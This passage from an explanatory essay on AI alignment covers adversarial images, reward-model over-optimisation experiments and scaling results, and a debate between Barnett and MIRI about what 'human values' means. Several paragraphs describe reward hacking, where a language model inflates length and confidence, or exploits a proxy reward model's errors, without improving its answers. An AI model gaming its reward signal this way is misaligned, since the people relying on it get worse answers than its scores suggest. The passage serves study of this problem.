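The changes are equally small, but the deliberate one has more than 300 times the effect. A network that tolerates frost and blur as well as people do may therefore still fail on an image designed to defeat it. Researchers have made road-sign classifiers misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on it.

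Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that many adversarial images exploit patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice or use. Value models probably rely on similar patterns. In a collection of ordinary answers, the longer and more confident ones may be better on average, so it is reasonable for a reward model to score them somewhat higher. But once training rewards length and confidence, a language model can increase both without improving the answer.

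For a carmaker, this is mainly a security problem, because it takes someone trying to fool the car. A developer of language models has the problem even without an attacker, because the training algorithm does the searching. People are probably vulnerable too. One participant in the debate over Grace's essay expects that an image designed to trigger a person's face recognition as strongly as possible would look just as unearthly.

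### Over-optimisation in experiments

To measure how far a score has drifted from the truth, researchers need to know the truth. They usually use a large reward model as a stand-in, called the "gold" standard. They train a smaller proxy on its labels, optimise for the proxy, and then score the results with the gold model. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a regular pattern with this method. As D grew, the gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to √D, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

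Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of answers. The results fit a simple formula, in which the gain is roughly proportional to

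√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest D that the developer allows. If K is smaller than ln M, the developer could safely optimise harder. If it is larger, extra optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. The logarithm makes additional data surprisingly weak. By the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

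The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. They conclude that optimising for a learned reward is much like using noisy comparisons to pick from normally distributed draws, which is close to the best-of-100 example. But their theory assumes normally distributed rewards, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences. The gold standard is also a reward model. If it makes the same error as the proxy, such as overrating confident answers, the experiment will count the resulting mistakes as successes.

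A more accurate proxy helps a good deal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares proxies that agreed with a gold model on 73.6, 85.7 and 95.2 per cent of pairs. Over-optimisation was most visible with the least accurate proxy, while the choice of training method made little difference with the most accurate one. This supports Grace, who expects the gap between learned and true values to shrink as the data improve. However, the comparison covers only as much optimisation as those training runs applied, and further optimisation might exploit errors in the most accurate proxy too.

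Developers can also collect new human feedback on the trained model's answers and retrain the reward model, which corrects the errors that training has started to exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Another option is a stricter limit on how far training can move the model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proved in 2025 that limiting a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, limits the damage in cases where limiting the KL divergence does not. The chi-squared divergence penalises a model heavily for making very rare answers common. For the model that uses a one-in-a-billion answer 1 per cent of the time, it is about 100,000. Kwa considers the guarantee restrictive in practice, because the limit also prevents the model from learning anything the original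 would almost never have done. The limit is therefore most useful when the original model is already good at the task.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Some of the disagreement between Barnett and MIRI comes from the word "values". One participant in their debate noticed that people were using it in two senses. In the first, human values are what people say they value when asked, or what they would choose in various situations now. In the second, they are what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". A language model can report values in the first sense, as can almost anyone. Working out values in the second sense might require new moral ideas, much as progress in physics requires new theories.

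Soares has something like the second sense in mind. He thinks sufficiently careful people could identify what is worth optimising for, but only indirectly, by pointing to what people would conclude after reflection. He doesn't want to use GPT-4's model of a person for this reflection, because small flaws in how it imitates human reasoning could lead to a very different conclusion.

Barnett replies that many tasks don't require so much. He notes that Yudkowsky himself advised developers to build AI systems for limited tasks before attempting one that acts on a complete account of what is good. To rescue the mother from the fire, a system needs to know only what her son would say if someone described the rescue to him. This is a fair answer as long as the system picks from a few ordinary rescues and the description is honest. It weakens as the system searches more and stranger plans, because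 people's present judgements are then less likely to cover the plan it chooses and more likely to be wrong about it.

Barnett also asked Soares to name a moral reasoning task that people can do but models would still fail at in a few years. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to arrive independently at the idea of deferring to people's reflection, though he said the test bears only indirectly on the ability he cares about. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) continue the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they complain that their critics have no standard argument to respond to, and turn instead to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.
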